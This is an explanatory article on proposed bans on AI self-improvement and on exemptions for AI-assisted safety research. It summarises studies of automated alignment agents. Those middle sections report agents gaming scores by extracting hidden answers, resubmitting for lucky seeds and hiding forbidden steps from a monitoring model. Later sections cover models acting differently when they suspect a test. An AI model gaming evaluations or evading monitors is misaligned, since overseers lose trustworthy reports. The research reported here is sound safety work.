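# Research exemptions that let AI assist safety work without training its successors

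## What would a ban on AI improving AI forbid, and what exemptions are proposed?

Recursive self-improvement (RSI) is a process in which AI systems design and build better AI systems, which in turn build better ones. During 2026, members of the US Congress and of the California legislature proposed banning or pausing it, and a research group had already drafted an international treaty that would stop most of the work RSI depends on. Safety researchers have a particular stake in the wording of a ban because many of them use AI assistants to study AI models, and what an assistant learns about one model can help a developer build the next. A research exemption, or carve-out, is a rule that permits, under stated conditions, something the ban would otherwise forbid. Writing an exemption that covers safety work and little else requires some technical distinctions.

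### Weights, training and inference

A modern AI model is a neural network, a long chain of arithmetic whose behaviour depends on billions of adjustable numbers called weights, or parameters. A training run sets these weights. A program feeds the network text cut into tokens (words or pieces of words), the network predicts the next token, and the program works out how much each weight contributed to the error. The program then nudges the weights in the direction that would have reduced the error, and repeats the process many thousands of times. Fine-tuning is a later and usually much smaller training run that changes an existing model's weights, using chosen examples or rewards for good answers.

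Inference means running a trained model to get outputs, which leaves its weights unchanged. Activations, the intermediate numbers the network computes as it runs, vary with the input, and researchers can record them.

A model's scaffold is the set of tools, memory and prompts that let it work as an agent, for example by searching files or running code. A better scaffold can make a model considerably more useful without changing its weights. A law against changing weights would therefore not cover scaffolds, though a law against "improving" AI systems might well cover them.

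Engineers count the computation in FLOP, or floating-point operations, each of them roughly one addition or one multiplication. For training there is a rule of thumb:

training FLOP ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens

The 6 is the approximate number of FLOP per parameter needed to train on one token, added up over two passes through the network. The forward pass uses each weight about once, in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP. The backward pass, which works back from the error to the corrections, takes about twice as many, or 4. Inference needs only the forward pass, so it takes about 2 FLOP per parameter for each token.

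Training a model with 10 billion parameters on 1 trillion tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁰ × 10¹² = 6 × 10²² FLOP. Fine-tuning the same model on 10 million tokens takes about 6 × 10¹⁷, a hundred-thousandth as much, and generating a 1,000-token answer takes about 2 × 10¹³. These estimates are rough, but good enough to show how much the three activities differ in computation. They leave out some of the computation needed to handle long texts, and for networks that use only part of their weights on each token, only the part in use should be counted.

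### An example: the search for a hidden goal

Suppose a lab worries that one of its models behaves well whenever it is tested but has a hidden goal that its developers never intended. The lab asks an AI assistant to investigate. The assistant is a second model that runs in a scaffold with access to the lab's computers.

The assistant plans the study and writes the code. It runs the suspect model on a large set of prompts and searches the activations for a pattern that appears where the hidden goal would matter. To test whether the pattern has any effect, it uses activation steering, which means adding a chosen vector (a list of numbers) to the activations while the model runs and checking whether the behaviour shifts.

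Next, the assistant trains a copy of the model to have a hidden goal that the researchers chose, to compare with the suspect model. Such a deliberately flawed model is called a model organism, by analogy with the laboratory mouse. If the assistant's method misses this known goal, a clean result on the suspect model is weak evidence that it has no hidden goal. Finally, the assistant proposes a fix, such as a change to the training data, which people at the lab might apply to the next model.

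Only the flawed copy requires a training run, which would probably be small. The proposed fix requires no training during the study, but it is the part most likely to affect a successor model, meaning a later, more capable general model that benefits from the research.

People could do all of this without an assistant, but more slowly. In August 2026, the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, described a project on an open problem in AI safety. Anthropic's models improved performance by 97%, while two human researchers with a similar five to seven days improved it by 23%. One project is thin evidence, but it suggests what safety teams would lose if a ban took away their assistants.

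### The treaty draft

The most detailed ban comes from the Technical Governance Team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with present methods to be catastrophic. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) proposes a coalition led by the United States and China that would limit the size of training runs and restrict research into better algorithms. Training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP would be illegal, runs in a band below that would need approval and monitoring, and small runs would need neither.

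To enforce this, the coalition would track down the world's AI chips and forbid anyone to keep more than the equivalent of 16 Nvidia H100 data-centre chips outside monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025. Monitoring inside the facilities would begin by distinguishing chips that run existing models from chips that train new ones.

This general design would restrict research such as inventing a better training method whether a person or an AI system did it, and people could keep using existing models. In the hidden-goal study, planning the work and reading activations would probably be allowed, because Scher and colleagues aim the research restrictions at work that advances towards superintelligence or would undermine verification. Whether the flawed copy would be allowed depends largely on how the draft defines training. The proposed fix, a better way to train models,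 is harder to classify. A related treaty text, If Anyone Builds It's *Article VIII*, would have an international body sort restricted research into Controlled and Banned categories, and the fix might fall into either.

Article IV, paragraph 4, of the draft also provides for exemptions, which could allow even training runs above the upper limit. This fits the plan's purpose. Scher and colleagues want the halt to last, potentially for decades, until researchers have solved critical alignment problems (how to give AI systems the aims their developers intend), and that requires safety research to continue during the halt. But if an exemption can override the size limit, the coalition would have to judge a large run by its purpose and conditions rather than its scale.

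### The bills in Congress

The broadest federal bill is the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar unveiled on 23 September 2026. Their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, defines superintelligence as a system that matches or exceeds human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. The definition also covers any system able to plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. The bill would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has rules and review procedures in place. Developers would then have to submit plans before development and obtain approval before public deployment, according to Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026). Individuals who violate the bans could face up to 20 years in prison,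 and companies could face what the sponsors call the corporate death penalty.

The most important part for safety research is a further ban on "precursor" traits. Del Schlangen, a critic of the bill who quoted its text in the magazine Reason in November 2026, found that it uses the term "recursive self-improvement" once and doesn't define it. The bill does define six characteristics that could lead to superintelligence, and it bans anyone from developing, possessing, funding or deploying, even internally, a system that displays any one of them. The first is the ability to automate AI research and development or "greatly accelerate" it. According to Roll Call, others are the ability to deceive humans and the ability of a system to modify its own functions.

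A test of this kind applies to what a system can do, regardless of how its owner uses it. An assistant able to run the hidden-goal study from start to finish could probably also speed up ordinary AI research. If so, the lab could not lawfully possess it, however harmless the study. The flawed copy has a similar problem, since the researchers would have trained it to conceal something from people. Freezing the assistant's weights would not help, because a frozen model keeps its capabilities.

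Neither the sponsors' summary nor the provisions that Schlangen quotes include an exemption for safety research. The summary is only one page and may omit exceptions, so it is weaker evidence than the full text, which is public as Senate bill 5493. According to the summary, the new agency would supervise the removal of dangerous capabilities from AI systems, which would require people and tools to do the technical work.

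Schlangen's main objection is that the bill would outlaw systems already in use, because its sponsors have described today's models as able to automate research towards smarter AI. Supporters may want that result. Sanders told reporters that if industry leaders admit they are losing control, it is irresponsible to let them build more advanced products, but Casar insisted that the bill would not pause all AI systems. In November Casar also called for a "skinny bill" in the next Congress that would ban only recursive self-improvement (RSI). When an interviewer asked how such a ban would work, he referred to the current bill. A narrower bill would need to define RSI, and its drafters could include an exemption in that definition.

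Representative Ro Khanna's proposed Human Control Over AI Act would instead ban models that recursively improve themselves, and models that "on their own" alter their basic goals or the controls people use to contain them and shut them down. The ban would lift only once the federal government has safeguards in place and an agency has approved the activity. The same agency would license the training and deployment of models, and independent auditors inside every frontier lab would report to it. Khanna had shared a summary with CNBC but had not yet introduced the bill when *'Civilizational extinction risk'* (Stan, 2026) described it on the technology site The Next Web on 29 September.

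That summary includes no exemption for safety research. Agency approval might serve as one, since a lab could ask permission for the hidden-goal study as it would for any other activity. The words "on their own" also help, because a person who trains a flawed copy is not a model changing its own objectives. But employees who disable safeguards, logging or containment systems would face criminal penalties, and safety researchers sometimes remove a safeguard from a test copy to learn what the model does without it. Unless the final text distinguishes the two cases, these researchers would have reason to worry about prosecution. Khanna based the bill on talks with AI safety nonprofits, including MIRI, so the drafters at least had access to people who know the problem.

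### California's moratorium package

On 18 November 2026, before the idea reached California's legislature, Governor Gavin Newsom released recommendations that included a power to cap the development and use of recursive self-improvement (RSI). Newsroom America's *Newsom's AI Safety Recommendations Draw Backing as Becerra Pledges January Action* (2026) explained RSI as a scenario in which a model "can design its own successor without human input". Under that definition, the scope of a cap would depend heavily on how much human input is enough for development to be permitted.

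On 7 December a California state senator introduced a package of bills that would establish a temporary moratorium on self-improving AI, strengthen human oversight of AI systems, create safety standards and require emergency shutdown plans, according to KTVU's *California senator introduces 'landmark' AI bills* (2026). The package probably belongs with the legislation that State Senator Josh Becker had announced three days earlier. His office's *Senator Becker introduces first-of-its-kind AI pacing legislation to protect consumers* promises transparency, accountability and "safeguards against rapidly escalating AI capabilities". According to The Information's *California Lawmakers to Unveil Pacing Bills; NSA May Restrict Cryptography Research*, Becker was expected to carry the main bill for slowing AI development. These announcements describe the legislation's aims but do not include its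 operative wording, a definition of self-improving AI or an exemption for safety research.

### Monitoring and conditional pacing

Two other proposals would leave all of the hidden-goal study lawful because they initially forbid nothing. Both respond to a July 2026 letter in which more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to help develop tools to deliberately pace automated AI development.

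Representatives George Whitesides, a Democrat, and Pat Harrigan, a Republican, introduced the Self-Improving AI Monitoring Act. According to *Rep. Whitesides Introduces Bipartisan Bill to Reduce the Risk of Superintelligent AI*, published by Whitesides' office, the bill would direct the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a federal testing body, to track how far AI systems can research and develop later models by themselves. Federal evaluators could ask developers for internal figures, including estimates of how much work AI completes without human review, and tests before deployment would measure a model's ability to do AI research. The bill would not prohibit any of this work, so it has nothing to exempt. It could still matter to a later ban, because a legislature that wants to restrict work done without human review needs to know how much of it there is.

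The IFP report describes limits that would apply only under certain conditions. It calls "pacing" a vague term and defines it in two steps. Policymakers would first specify which automated research activities are likely to pose severe risks and, after careful analysis, set thresholds for them. If an activity crossed its threshold, they would create incentives to move computing power and staff into spreading existing AI capabilities more widely or into research that makes further automation safer. Safety research needs no exemption under this scheme because the incentives are partly meant to move resources into it.

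IFP favors waiting because it considers the evidence mixed. It sees empirical support for the automation of AI research, but finds it less clear how much this will accelerate capabilities and how dangerous that would be, and a slowdown could delay economic growth and new cures. Even a paced form of automated research might allow much faster progress than in 2026. Advocates of an immediate ban would reply that a threshold is useful only if someone notices in time that a lab has crossed it. IFP partly concedes this when it asks how long policymakers would have to decide if progress remains exponential. It also leaves open which activities should count. This raises the same problem as an exemption, because an official would still have to tell safety research from risky research to move resources from the second to the first.

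### Four procedural rules

One way to draw that line is by purpose, exempting work that aims at safety. But an official would then have to judge intentions, and the same experiment can serve two aims. The alternative is to regulate procedure regardless of purpose, with rules on which model does the work, what it may write to, who authorises a change, and who operates the training. Four such rules recur in the discussion.

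Under a **frozen assistant** rule, a lab may use an AI assistant for exempt research only if the assistant's weights stay unchanged after a stated date. The lab may not fine-tune the assistant on the results of the research or replace it with a newer version. It may run the assistant as much as it likes and give it a better scaffold. The rule by itself does not prohibit using a frozen assistant to train another model.

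A **read-only weights** rule lets the assistant inspect and run a model's weights but not change them. It limits only the assistant's permissions on the lab's computers. People can still change the weights, and the assistant may describe in full detail what change they should make. The rule has to state whether it covers copies, because an assistant that can copy the weights and edit the copy effectively has write access.

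**Human approval of weight changes.** A named person must authorise any change to a model's weights before it takes effect. An AI assistant may still design the change, write the code and argue for it. A single training run alters the weights many thousands of times, so nobody could approve each alteration separately. A workable version would have people approve whole runs or the finished result.

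A ban on AI-run training jobs would forbid an AI system to design, launch or adjust a training run without a person deciding each step. This is stricter than a rule that only requires human approval. A researcher who signs off a plan in the morning and lets the assistant run the experiments overnight satisfies an approval rule, provided her signature covers those runs, but breaks this one. People could still train models, use the assistant's advice, and let it analyse the results.

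None of the proposals described above, as published or as summarised by their sponsors, sets out these four rules as an exemption for safety research. The rules are mainly options under discussion, though some resemble parts of the proposals. The treaty draft's distinction between running existing models and training new ones is close to the idea of a frozen assistant, but the draft restricts training in general and sets no freezing date for research tools. Human approval and the bar on AI-run training address the same concern as Khanna's phrase "on their own" and the Californian definition of RSI as work without human input. Read-only access has no counterpart in any of the proposals, but it is an ordinary computer security practice that could be made a legal condition.

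The rules bear on the hidden-goal study as follows, if each applies alone and on a literal reading.

| Step of the study | Frozen assistant | Read-only weights | Human approval of weight changes | No AI-run training jobs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plan the study | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Read the activations | Free | Free | Free | Free |
| Steer the activations | Free | Free, if only stored weights count | Free, if only stored weights count | Free |
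| Train a flawed copy | Free, if the assistant itself stays unchanged | Closed to the assistant if the rule covers copies; people may do it | Allowed once a person approves | People must decide each step |
| Propose a fix for the next model | Free | Free | Free | Free |

Building the flawed copy is almost the only step the four rules hinder. A lab following all four could still build one with people running the training and the assistant advising, though it would take somewhat longer. None of the rules prevents the assistant from proposing the fix, because a proposal is text and changes no weights. The lab's staff could then use the fix to train the next model without breaking any of the rules, because they would have authorised the change and run the training themselves.

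## How much safety research can an AI do if its own weights are frozen?

A frozen assistant may still train other models unless a second rule, such as a ban on AI-run training jobs, forbids it. The two rules are easy to confuse because "frozen" suggests that nobody is training anything. A freeze doesn't immediately limit research, which needs only inference from the assistant itself, but a ban on training other models immediately rules out whole kinds of experiment.

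### Which tasks need training

Literature reviews, theoretical work, programming, behavioural audits and red-teaming require only inference, which means running models without changing any weights. For a behavioural audit, the model under study has to run as well as the assistant, which puts it in simulated situations and records what it does. Petri, an open-source auditing tool, automates this over multi-turn conversations. Red-teaming, the deliberate search for inputs that make a model misbehave, works in much the same way.

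Analyzing internal signals is also mostly inference, but researchers often use a probe to interpret the activations they record. A probe is a small classifier trained to predict something from those activations, such as whether the model treats a statement as true. It has its own weights, though very few, so a literal ban on AI-run training would cover probes and some ordinary statistical methods unless the drafters set a minimum size.

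Other research requires training. An assistant can argue that a new training method would make models more honest, but to find out, someone has to train a model with the method and measure the result. Researchers also need to train comparison models, including model organisms.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, supported two experiments in 2026 that fall into this group. In both, Claude models with frozen weights trained many other models.

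### The April experiment

Weak-to-strong supervision means training a capable model with only a less capable one as its teacher. Researchers study it as a stand-in for supervising AI systems smarter than people, which they expect to be necessary later. The teacher's labels contain mistakes, and the student has to learn the task without learning the mistakes.

In April 2026 Wen, Qiu and colleagues, in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, reported an attempt to hand this problem to AI agents. They used two small open models from the Qwen family, a teacher with 0.5 billion parameters and a student with 4 billion. The main task was to predict which of two chatbot replies was the preferred one. The measure of success was the performance gap recovered (PGR):

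PGR = (student taught by the weak teacher − weak teacher) ÷ (student taught with correct answers − weak teacher)

Each term is a score on test questions kept out of the training data. Suppose the teacher gets 60% right and the student could reach 80% if it learned from correct answers. A student that reaches 70% by learning from the weak teacher's answers has recovered half the gap, a PGR of 0.5. A PGR of 0 means the student does no better than its teacher, and a PGR of 1 means it does as well as it would have with correct answers.

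Two of the researchers spent seven days tuning four existing methods, and their best PGR was 0.23. Nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 then worked on the same problem. Each had an isolated computing environment and a deliberately vague research direction, and all nine shared findings and code. They chose their own ideas, trained student models when they wanted, and sent predictions to a server that returned the PGR. Within five days, or 800 hours in total across the nine copies, they reached 0.97. This cost about $18,000 in computing and model use, or about $22 per agent-hour. IFP reported these two scores as improvements of 23% and 97%, but they are shares of a gap, not gains in accuracy.

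The comparison somewhat favors the AI. Two people working eight hours a day for a week put in 112 hours, a seventh of what the agents had. The agents could also submit unlimited predictions, which Wen and colleagues acknowledge turned the test set into a validation set. A validation set is data used to choose between methods, and the chosen method tends to look better on it than it is.

Tests on new tasks give a better idea of how well the agents' methods work. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) reports that the best method scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on coding, which was still double the human baseline for coding. The second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made coding performance worse. Wen and colleagues also took a method that had scored 0.78 in the original setting and tried it on a production model, Claude Sonnet 4, using the company's own training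 systems. It gained half a point, which was within the noise. They suspect the cause was their simple way of extracting the model's judgements, but they also found that the agents' ideas tend to exploit peculiarities of the data and models they are given.

The agents also gamed the score in ways that none of the researchers had predicted. On the mathematics task, one noticed that the most common answer to a problem was usually right and told the student to choose it, without using the teacher. On the coding task, agents ran the programs to see whether they worked. Some agents worked out the hidden answers by changing one prediction at a time and checking whether the PGR rose. Others trained with many random seeds (the arbitrary starting numbers that make each run slightly different) and kept the run that happened to score best. The researchers disqualified the entries they caught. Limiting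 submissions helped only when the limit was extremely tight, at around ten submissions over hundreds of hours of work.

### The August study

Four months later, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner) extended the approach to ten faults that researchers can already measure. These included deception, jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful), sycophancy (giving in to a user's false belief) and reward hacking (exploiting a flawed measure of success). For each fault, five agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to train it out of a small open model with 2 to 7 billion parameters.

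Four further agents first surveyed the existing literature. Each of the five then spent up to 48 hours repeating a loop: propose a method, write it up as a short paper, train the model for about 30 minutes on one data-centre chip, and receive scores from a separate evaluator. The score on each benchmark was the fraction of the gap between the untrained model's result and a perfect one that the method closed. The evaluator combined the scores from three to five benchmarks using their geometric mean, which drops to zero if any benchmark fails to improve. It rejected any method that clearly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions. A monitor, also built on Claude, read the code before each run and refused methods that used benchmark data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model.

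The best methods closed between 26% (sycophancy) and 96% (reward hacking) of the gap. They also reduced all ten faults on a further benchmark that the agents never saw, and the gains carried over to models 1.8 to 4.7 times larger. For example, the agents developed the method against deception on a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model, and it still worked on a 9-billion-parameter one. Petri audits mostly matched the benchmark results. These transfer results are considerably better than April's, probably in part because the agents had to satisfy several benchmarks at once. When Chen and colleagues let them optimise for only one, the result did not generalise.

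As a human baseline, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years in the field had up to eight hours each to devise a method. They produced 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, and the best AI method did better on all seven. For deception, Anthropic reported in its summary of the study that the AI closed 85% of the gap and the researchers closed 20%, but the researchers' figure is the average of six ideas. Claude's best method was only 20% better than the best of the six. Chen and colleagues do not treat this as a direct contest because the researchers could not test and revise their ideas, whereas each AI result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Cost may matter more to a lab, because an agent used about $4 of model time an hour and the researchers were paid $150 an hour.

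A second monitor found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%), a lower rate than the April experiment might suggest. In most of these, the agent resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping for a lucky score. In the others, agents imitated the format of a benchmark or hid a forbidden step from the reviewer, and none of those attempts reached the top three on its leaderboard. But the monitor relied partly on the agents' written reasoning, and Chen and colleagues note that these agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

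In the last part of the study, Claude Sonnet 5 worked on a model slightly more capable than itself, an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had not yet had most of its alignment training. This time Sonnet 5 could write training data but could not change the training method. It tested more than 50 sets of data in about 60 hours. The best set contained about 2,400 examples and closed 65% of the gap on a Petri audit, compared with 72% for the released Opus 4.8, which had full alignment training. The audit covered only the ten faults in the study, and nobody checked whether the gains would last through further training on other tasks.

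### What each rule would leave

No agent in either study changed its own weights, so a frozen assistant rule would have permitted both studies, provided the freezing date came after the release of the Claude models involved. But it would stop some of the follow-ups the researchers propose, such as training future agents on these agents' research logs.

A ban on AI-run training jobs would have stopped the central loop of both.

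| Part of the work | If only the assistant is frozen | If the assistant also may not run training jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Survey literature, propose methods, write code | Continues | Continues |
| Audit a model with Petri, check transcripts for cheating | Continues | Continues |
| Read the internal signals of an existing model | Continues | Continues, if small probes are exempt |
| Test a training method and revise it after each score | Continues | Continues only if people decide each run |
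| Retrain the assistant on what it learned | Stops | People may do it, if no freeze applies |

Having a person start each run at the pace of the August study, 150 attempts in 48 hours, would mean deciding on a new run about every 20 minutes, day and night. A lab could collect proposals into batches, but the agents would then get fewer rounds of revision. That may be a serious loss, because most of their advantage seems to come from revising. On six of the seven faults with a human baseline, their early methods were worse than the best human idea, and they needed between 3 and 15 hours of trial and error to overtake it. Wen and colleagues likewise found that agents did worse when they had to follow a fixed sequence of steps than when they could run a small test first and change their plan.

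The work on Opus 4.8 would adapt much more easily. The training method was fixed, the agent only wrote data, and the 50 trials took 60 hours. That is a little under one trial an hour, which a small team working in shifts could review. By the measure used, the result was nearly as good as the company's own training. So a ban on AI-run training would slow this kind of research without ending it, and the slowdown would depend on how many rounds of trial and error a problem takes.

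### How a frozen assistant ages

The cost of freezing the assistant itself arrives later. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI capabilities, tracks progress with a measure called the time horizon: the length of task, in the time a skilled person would need, that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months in November, on tasks that mostly involve software. If other models go on improving at that rate, an assistant frozen for *t* months falls behind them by a factor of

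lag = 2^(t ÷ 3.6)

At this rate, the length of tasks that the best models can manage grows about 3-fold in six months, 10-fold (2^3.33) in a year and, if the trend lasts that long, 100-fold in two years. The best public models in November managed tasks of up to 27 hours. An assistant frozen at that level would have the same limit a year later, when new models would be handling tasks of about 270 hours, or nearly seven working weeks.

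This lag is relative to models that keep improving. If a ban stops everyone from improving models, the lag is zero, however long the freeze lasts. A ban on recursive self-improvement alone would probably leave a lag somewhere in between, because people could still improve models without AI help. An earlier METR study suggested that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). If losing this help stretched the doubling time to 7.2 months, a year's freeze would leave the assistant behind by a factor of about 3.

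The factor of 10 is a fairly robust summary of the recent trend. In January, METR (2026) estimated a doubling time of 131 days for models since 2023, which gives a sevenfold lag after a year. An analysis of that update, *METR Time Horizons*, put the current pace at about tenfold a year and expected it to slow in 2026 or 2027. The November figure shows no slowdown yet. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated the trend to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation. A 10% error in the doubling time would put the lag after a year between 8 and 13. The horizons themselves, including the 27 hours, are much less certain than the lag, because a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

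It is harder to tell how the lag affects research. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, compared 26 models on 228 tasks and found that raising the time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 took much less improvement than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours. Equal multiples are therefore not equally hard to achieve. But the relationship between horizon and ability is close to regular outside the range of 2 to 30 minutes, so a tenfold lag at today's horizons probably reflects a substantial gap in ability.

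Benchmark trends may not match performance on real research. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared forecasts of models' time horizons, the length of task they complete 80% of the time, with data from inside OpenAI and Google. Horizons extrapolated from METR's chart were 33 times those OpenAI observed in its own work and 41 times Google's. OpenAI's internal horizon also grew much more slowly between June and October than the extrapolation predicted. If Naam is right, today's assistants are less useful for messy research than their benchmark scores suggest, but a frozen one would also go out of date more slowly.

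A frozen assistant can still take in new knowledge. Each round of the August study began with a fresh session, and the agents used a memory file and a shared forum to carry over what they had learned. When Chen and colleagues removed the forum from a trial on sycophancy, the share of the gap closed fell from 23% to 17%. Removing the literature survey in another trial cut it from 29% to 21%. Each figure comes from a single run, so the size of these effects is uncertain, but the results suggest that a lab could keep a frozen assistant useful for longer by giving it good records and recent papers.

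An AI with frozen weights can do more safety research if it has recent papers to read. *Some of the ways the IABIED plan can backfire*, a critique of the shutdown plan in the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, warns that a ban on publishing AI research would impair safety research because the two overlap so much. Such a ban would hinder frozen assistants more than most researchers. When the August agents worked on sycophancy, 98% of the methods they proposed were variations on one published technique.

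The experiment with Sonnet 5 and Opus 4.8 comes closest to directly testing whether an older assistant can help align a newer model. The result is encouraging, but the two models were close in age and capability. They score 156 and 158 on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one number. Freezing an assistant's weights for a year while other AI development continued would create a much wider gap, and nobody has run the experiment with a gap that large.

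### Are present models good enough?

Even with no lag, late-2026 assistants might be too weak for the research that a halt is supposed to make time for. Both Anthropic studies used problems with a score to optimise. Wen and colleagues conclude that the bottleneck in such research is moving from having and testing ideas to designing good evaluations. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff judged none of the results useful, as Newsroom America reported. Models also did worse than people at grading philosophical arguments. Designing an evaluation needs no training run, so every rule discussed so far would allow an assistant to attempt it, and the limit here is the assistant's ability.

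MIRI's treaty draft assumes that alignment research will be slow. Scher and colleagues argue that alignment is probably a hard technical problem and that researchers will struggle to be confident in any solution. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially, but it might also be too short. If the halt can last for decades, research at human speed may be enough, and smarter assistants matter less. Sceptics of automated alignment research also tend to think that an AI able to do the hard parts of the work would already be too dangerous to trust with it, and so upgrading the assistant would not solve the problem.

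A critic who was very probably Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project objected to the draft in detail on an online forum. The project later published a rival proposal called *AI 2040: Plan A*. He agreed that the world might need to halt for decades but not that it definitely would. He argued that banning AI research would badly slow alignment work, which needs time, computing power, money, talented people, smarter AI research assistants, and smarter models to experiment on. He would let researchers use models as capable as they can safely control. He added that his group had run war games of such a regime and that it often broke down, which is a reason to do as much research as possible early.

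One participant on the draft's side thought the objection was largely about matters the new international body could settle itself. If safety researchers needed more computing power, they could petition the body, a panel of independent experts could confirm the need, and the body could commission a data centre. This participant thought the critic's plan is built around such exemptions, while MIRI's treats them as exceptions. Another participant on the draft's side thought the dispute would matter little in practice, because any deal would take at least a year, and more likely three, and by then AI would already have reached the limit of what is safe. In this participant's view, researchers could do a great deal with the AI available by then, but an assistant able to carry out research from start to finish would be unacceptably dangerous at scale.

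In the August study, agents carried out useful research from start to finish, which shows that such research takes less capability than the participant's remark implies. But the agents worked on small models, on problems with clear scores and under constant monitoring, so their success doesn't show that the same arrangement would be safe at scale or on harder problems.

In 2023, the AI researcher Nora Belrose made a related case in an essay arguing that an AI pause would probably backfire. She argued that alignment researchers learn by trying their ideas on real models, and that a pause would cut off the supply of better models. She pointed to the years before large language models, when alignment work was mostly theoretical and, in her view, achieved little. Her argument mainly concerns the models that researchers study. It applies less to a freeze imposed in 2026, because researchers would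 have far more capable models than they had in 2023, but it still applies to faults that appear only in systems more capable than today's. Chen and colleagues similarly warn that some failures have no benchmark because they were too minor in weaker models for anyone to build one.

The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, who works at Anthropic but writes for himself, supports both restraint and automated alignment research. He argues that human alignment researchers are too scarce and too slow, so a key goal of any restraint should be to allow automated alignment research. He doubts that countries could sustain a halt for decades. Because people would keep dying of other causes and civilisation would keep facing other risks during a delay, he also roughly estimates how much progress would justify one. He concludes that each further year is worth it if it cuts the risk from misaligned AI by somewhere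 between 0.1 and 1 percentage point. He thinks this would be easy to achieve for some years, though maybe not for decades. By this standard, a frozen assistant only needs to help keep the risk falling fast enough, even if it doesn't solve alignment.

Carlsmith also prefers a series of checkpoints to a single pause, with the standards for moving on applied again at each level of capability. This would suggest an exemption with a freezing date that moves. A lab could keep one assistant for a year or two, then replace it with a newer model that had passed review. This would limit how far the assistant lagged behind, but somebody would have to build the newer model, which a strict ban forbids.

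Whether the freezing date moves affects safety as well as speed, because a freeze preserves an assistant's faults along with its skills. Chen and colleagues want to train agents whose reasoning is easier to monitor, and Wen and colleagues suggest training them to produce ideas that people can follow. Anthropic hopes that better weak-to-strong methods could eventually train agents to judge research that has no clear score, where present models are weakest. All three plans involve changing the assistant's weights. If the freezing date were fixed, a lab that caught its assistant cheating could add monitors, restrict its tools or stop using it, but could not train it to stop.

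## Does steering or patching a model count as changing its weights?

A lab barred from retraining a faulty assistant could still intervene while the assistant runs, for example by weakening an internal signal that accompanies cheating. This leaves the weight file untouched, but some of these interventions have exactly the same effect as editing the weights, so the drafters of a ban would have to decide whether to count them as weight changes.

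### Three interventions in a running model

A language model consists of a stack of layers, often several dozen. For each token, a list of several thousand numbers, the internal signal *h*, passes up through the stack. Each layer computes something from the list and adds the result back in. Many concepts correspond roughly to directions in *h*. The further *h* points in a concept's direction, the more strongly the model represents that concept.

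Suppose researchers worry that a model behaves better when it suspects it is being tested. They want to see how it behaves without that suspicion and find out where in the network the suspicion arises.

Steering adds a vector *v* to the signal:

h → h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α weakens the concept. As *From Weights to Activations* (2026) explains, researchers pick a concept, compute its direction, and add the vector at chosen layers while the model generates text. To find the direction, they can collect prompts that look like tests and prompts that look like real use, and subtract one average from the other:

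v = average h on test-like prompts − average h on ordinary prompts

*Disentangling Verbalized Evaluation Awareness and Refusal through Neuron-Level Intervention* (2026) used 16 such pairs of prompts. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) extracted a direction for test awareness from each of six open models with 7 to 49 billion parameters.

Ablation removes whatever part of the signal lies along *v*. If *v* has length 1, the number vᵀh (multiply the matching entries and add up the products) measures how far the signal extends along it, and

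h → h − v(vᵀh) = (I − vvᵀ)h

Here I is the identity matrix, which leaves any vector unchanged, and vvᵀ picks out a vector's component along *v*. To see how ablation differs from steering, suppose the signal is h = (2, 1) and v = (0.6, 0.8), so that vᵀh = 2. Ablation leaves (0.8, −0.6), which has no component along *v*, while steering with α = −1 leaves (1.4, 0.2), which still has a component of 1. If the original component were only 0.5, the same steering would overshoot to −0.5, while ablation would again leave zero.

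Patching needs two runs. The researcher runs the model on a test-like prompt and saves the signal at one layer and one token. She then runs it on a matching ordinary prompt and overwrites the signal at the same place:

h (ordinary run) → h (test-like run)

If the model now behaves as if someone were testing it, the copied signal carried the suspicion. She can repeat this at other layers and tokens to map where the suspicion forms. Steering and ablation are better for checking whether the behaviour depends on the suspicion.

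*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) used steering to check whether its scores were too low because models hid the bias when they noticed a test. In Llama 3.3 Nemotron, a 49-billion-parameter model, suppressing test awareness hardly changed the self-preservation score. Steering the model to suspect a test cut the score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so suspicion does make this model look safer. But phrases that revealed suspicion were rare without steering (0.8%), so there was little to suppress and the original score was probably sound.

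Steering can be imprecise. In the experiment with 16 pairs of prompts, it reduced the rate at which the model said it suspected a test only from 14% to 11%, and the model also refused fewer harmful requests. Adjusting selected neurons reduced that rate far more, with a similar change in refusals. Some models can also be trained to notice steering. *Steering Awareness* (2025) trained seven models to report when someone had added a vector to their signals, and they detected up to 95.5% of cases involving concepts they had not met in training, with no false alarms. Noticing the vector did not help the models resist it.

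### The same behaviour from two different files

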